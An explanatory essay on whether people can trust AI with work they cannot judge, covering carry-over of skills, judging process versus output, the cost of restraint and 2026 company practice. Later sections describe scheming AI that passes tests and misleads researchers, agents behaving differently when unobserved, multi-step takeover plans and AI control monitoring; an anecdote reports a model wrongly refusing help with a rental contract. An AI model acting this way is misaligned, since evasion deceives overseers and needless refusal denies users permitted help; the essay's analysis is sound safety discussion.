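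All of this progress depended on having correct answers. The agents could improve their methods because a server checked the student's answers against them. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, both to score the student and to train the model that sets the ceiling. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have correct answers for tasks that people can't evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues point out more generally that you can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if you can't judge performance on that task.

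One example is the task of designing an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. Developers could instead train an AI on a task that is easier to score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, so the skill might carry over. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests, and nobody will be able to tell from its scores.

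*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has the same limit. Its automated researchers worked on ten known faults in models, all measurable by public benchmarks or automated audits, and the paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

Direct training on human ratings, or on a model's critiques of its own work, may explain why models are good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. People can judge writing fairly well, so Bowkis and colleagues consider this a better explanation than the one people sometimes give, that the skill carried over from training on mathematics and code. Irving thinks companies have trained models on the models' own critiques since reasoning models appeared, but he can't be sure because he wasn't working at one of those companies.

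There is better evidence that general traits carry over, both good and bad. Irving describes a study in which training a model to write insecure code led it to praise dictators. He also mentions recent work at OpenAI in which training on good behaviour led to better behaviour elsewhere. If traits go together like this, training on tasks that people can judge might produce a model that also behaves well on tasks they can't. Irving is hopeful about this but thinks nobody understands it well, and heavy training could break the connections between traits.

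His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that much more capable models would surely generalise better than Sparrow did. Irving agreed that they might, but said that Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a rental contract, apparently because it mistook his question for a cyberattack. One refusal is weak evidence, but it's a reminder that even the best public models still misjudge simple situations.

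Researchers can test carry-over slightly beyond the range of tasks people can judge, either with sandwiching experiments or by waiting until the answers are known. Each success is a reason to expect the next step to work, but a weaker one if something important changes when models become better than every expert, as Irving fears. Tests on easier tasks can't settle whether that will happen.

### Trusting the doctor

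A second objection to keeping AI to tasks that people can judge is that people can often judge how somebody works when they can't judge the work itself. Most patients can't judge a prescription, for example, but they still take the pills. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check its equations, or find out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both, and rely more on the process when they can't judge the output.

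Researchers who review a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right, so they can look for honest mistakes. Carlsmith points out that they may lack that reassurance with an AI. They would then need to inspect its work more closely than they have ever had to inspect each other's.

Patients have several reasons to trust a doctor, and AI has only some of them:

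| Why patients trust doctors | Is it true of AI? |
|---|---|
| They passed exams and practised under supervision. | AI can pass many of the same exams, but a person who passes usually has other skills that the exam doesn't test, and an AI may not. |
| Their earlier patients did well. | Partly. AI can build up a record on tasks with clear results, but a new model may behave differently from the old one. |
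| Other doctors would notice bad treatment. | Only on tasks that some person, or some trustworthy AI, can judge. |
| They have human motives, and most want their patients to recover. | Nobody can yet be sure what a model is aiming at. |
| They could lose their licence. | The company that made the AI could face penalties, but it's unclear whether a threat to the model would have the same effect. |

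The third row is the most important. A patient can't judge the prescription, but another doctor can, and so can someone who compares the records of thousands of patients. Patients who trust doctors are therefore relying on other people's judgement. On a task that nobody can judge, people would have no such judgement to rely on.

Researchers can run the same AI model thousands of times in different situations and look at its internal activity, which they can't do with a doctor. Carlsmith describes this as learning how a model's behaviour carries over from areas where people can judge its outputs to areas where they can't. Judging the process therefore depends on the same question about carry-over, though researchers may also be able to see why a model behaves as it does.

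Another approach, which Carlsmith discusses, would be to train an AI to imitate a particular expert. If the AI copied the expert closely enough that people could trust it to do what the expert would do, even in new situations, they could rely on its research as they rely on the expert's. It's unclear whether this would work, or whether the expert would have written enough to train on.

A scheming AI could undermine much of this evidence by behaving well in every test, and a sufficiently capable one might also change its internal activity to mislead researchers. Carlsmith therefore thinks that detecting and preventing scheming is an especially important part of judging the process. If researchers could do this reliably, the strong form of the premise would be too strict. For now, they can't check an AI's motives, so they would have to trust it if they gave it work they couldn't check.

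### What restraint would cost

How much people would lose under the strong form depends on what counts as judging. If it includes running a proof checker or comparing a season of storm forecasts with what happened, people could still use AI for much of mathematics and science. They would lose its help with questions whose answers come too late or can't be tested, such as those in long-range policy and philosophy. They would also lose speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

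Some of the lost work would be safety research. Carlsmith worries that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans. A rule meant to keep people safe could then leave them unprepared for more capable AI. To avoid this, people would have to slow down the rest of AI development too, and Carlsmith doubts that they would agree to slow it by much.

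His own plan starts with experimental safety research, which people can judge. AI that did this research as well as top experts could run huge numbers of tests on oversight methods and on ways of looking inside models. People could use what they learned to judge the more conceptual research, and then hand some of that to AI too. At every step, they would become able to judge the work before they gave it to AI. The plan fails if building the first trustworthy AI researcher already requires conceptual advances that people can't make or judge without AI help.

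Carlsmith also finds some comfort in other industries having the same problem. A company that wants AI to write business strategies or find cancer treatments needs to know whether the results are any good, so it will pay for better ways to judge them. Some of those methods should help with safety research, but they might arrive too late, after AI has begun to improve itself quickly.

Irving thinks the benefits of going faster are smaller than they look. People have only begun to learn how to use existing models, so he expects enormous economic growth even if all new training stopped. He admits a trade-off, because stronger models would do more things better and probably more cheaply. He also expects that training methods which make AI safe may be two to ten times slower than the alternatives. A company could accept that delay during a pause, but could hardly do so while racing its competitors.

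The hardest part of this objection is that if only careful companies hold back, careless ones may build the most powerful AI, in which case restraint will have made things worse. Irving agrees that it's hard for one company to slow down alone. But he thinks a joint slowdown might take agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and the leaders of a few countries, and that one company's decision could bring the others much closer to agreeing. He says the heads of AI companies don't want to hear that argument, and he finds their reasons for waiting for each other rather convenient.

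Bodkin and colleagues expect that competition could lead companies to weaken comprehension audits over time, and they think a legal requirement would be the strongest protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this of everyone. Neither promise includes testing whether staff understand the work.

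These drawbacks are mainly arguments against the strong form. A company that stops rewarding a model for work that people can't judge well can keep using the model, and it avoids teaching the model to hide mistakes. The model may still perform somewhat worse by some measures, including ratings from users who can't see those mistakes.

### When every output passes

Even if every company followed the strong form, that might not be enough. An agent could write a thousand sound programs while people were checking, and do something quite different when it could tell that nobody was. The reviewers would have judged every program correctly, but they would be wrong to assume that the agent behaves the same way when unchecked.

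Resolution, which Irving helped to found, makes this its main concern. It wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in situations people control, such as training and testing, will also behave well in situations they don't. It calls most AI companies' methods reactive, because they work until they fail and give little warning before they do. This argument is about what could happen and doesn't show how often models behave differently when unobserved. But judging outputs more accurately would not address the concern, because the outputs that matter are the ones people don't see.

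A harmful plan could also consist of harmless-looking steps. Reed recalled an argument by Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, that models won't learn to take over the world. Shah argued that companies will mostly train models on tasks that take a week or at most a month, which is too short for a takeover to be a useful strategy. Irving replied that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model might need only a week to write a plan that takes years, and less than a week for each step. People might then judge every step correctly without seeing that the plan is harmful.

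The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to how much harm an AI could do while working on it. Tidying up a company's code is easy to judge, but an agent needs access to the company's systems to do it. Developers therefore need to limit what an AI can access as well as what they ask it to do. Researchers in AI control develop such limits, along with monitoring meant to work even if a model tries to evade it. Bodkin and colleagues see AI control as a complement to human understanding, because people write and maintain the control systems and need to know how they work.

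### What AI companies do in 2026

No leading AI company keeps to the strong form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic said in August that Claude led 26% of its research and development work. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised it and approved the result. The definition doesn't require the person to understand it.

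Some staff say openly that they don't. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people there were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". Another, who posts under the name roon, said that they had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read the first one's work, although people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are two people's impressions, but they fit the figures. People could probably still judge much of this work if they had the time.

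Irving guesses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on a similar mixture of training models to have a generally good character, using models to help supervise training, and monitoring the results closely so that they can correct bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will.

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They are probably right if the term covers only debate and amplification. The human trials of debate and OpenAI's work on summarising books were research projects, and the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Anthropic's production systems was tested in a single experiment and didn't help.

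If the claim covers any use of AI to judge outputs for training, it is too broad. Irving counts constitutional AI as a form of scalable oversight, and Anthropic has said that it trains Claude this way. A model judges outputs by a written set of principles, and its judgements become part of the training signal. Companies also keep many details of their training secret, so they may be using other, undocumented protocols.

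The lack of public records makes it hard for outsiders to learn from whatever the companies have tried, and it leaves Irving's main worry unanswered. He says today's experiments can't show how a debate between superintelligent models would go, because models' arguments still break down after a few rounds, while people can sustain an argument for hours.
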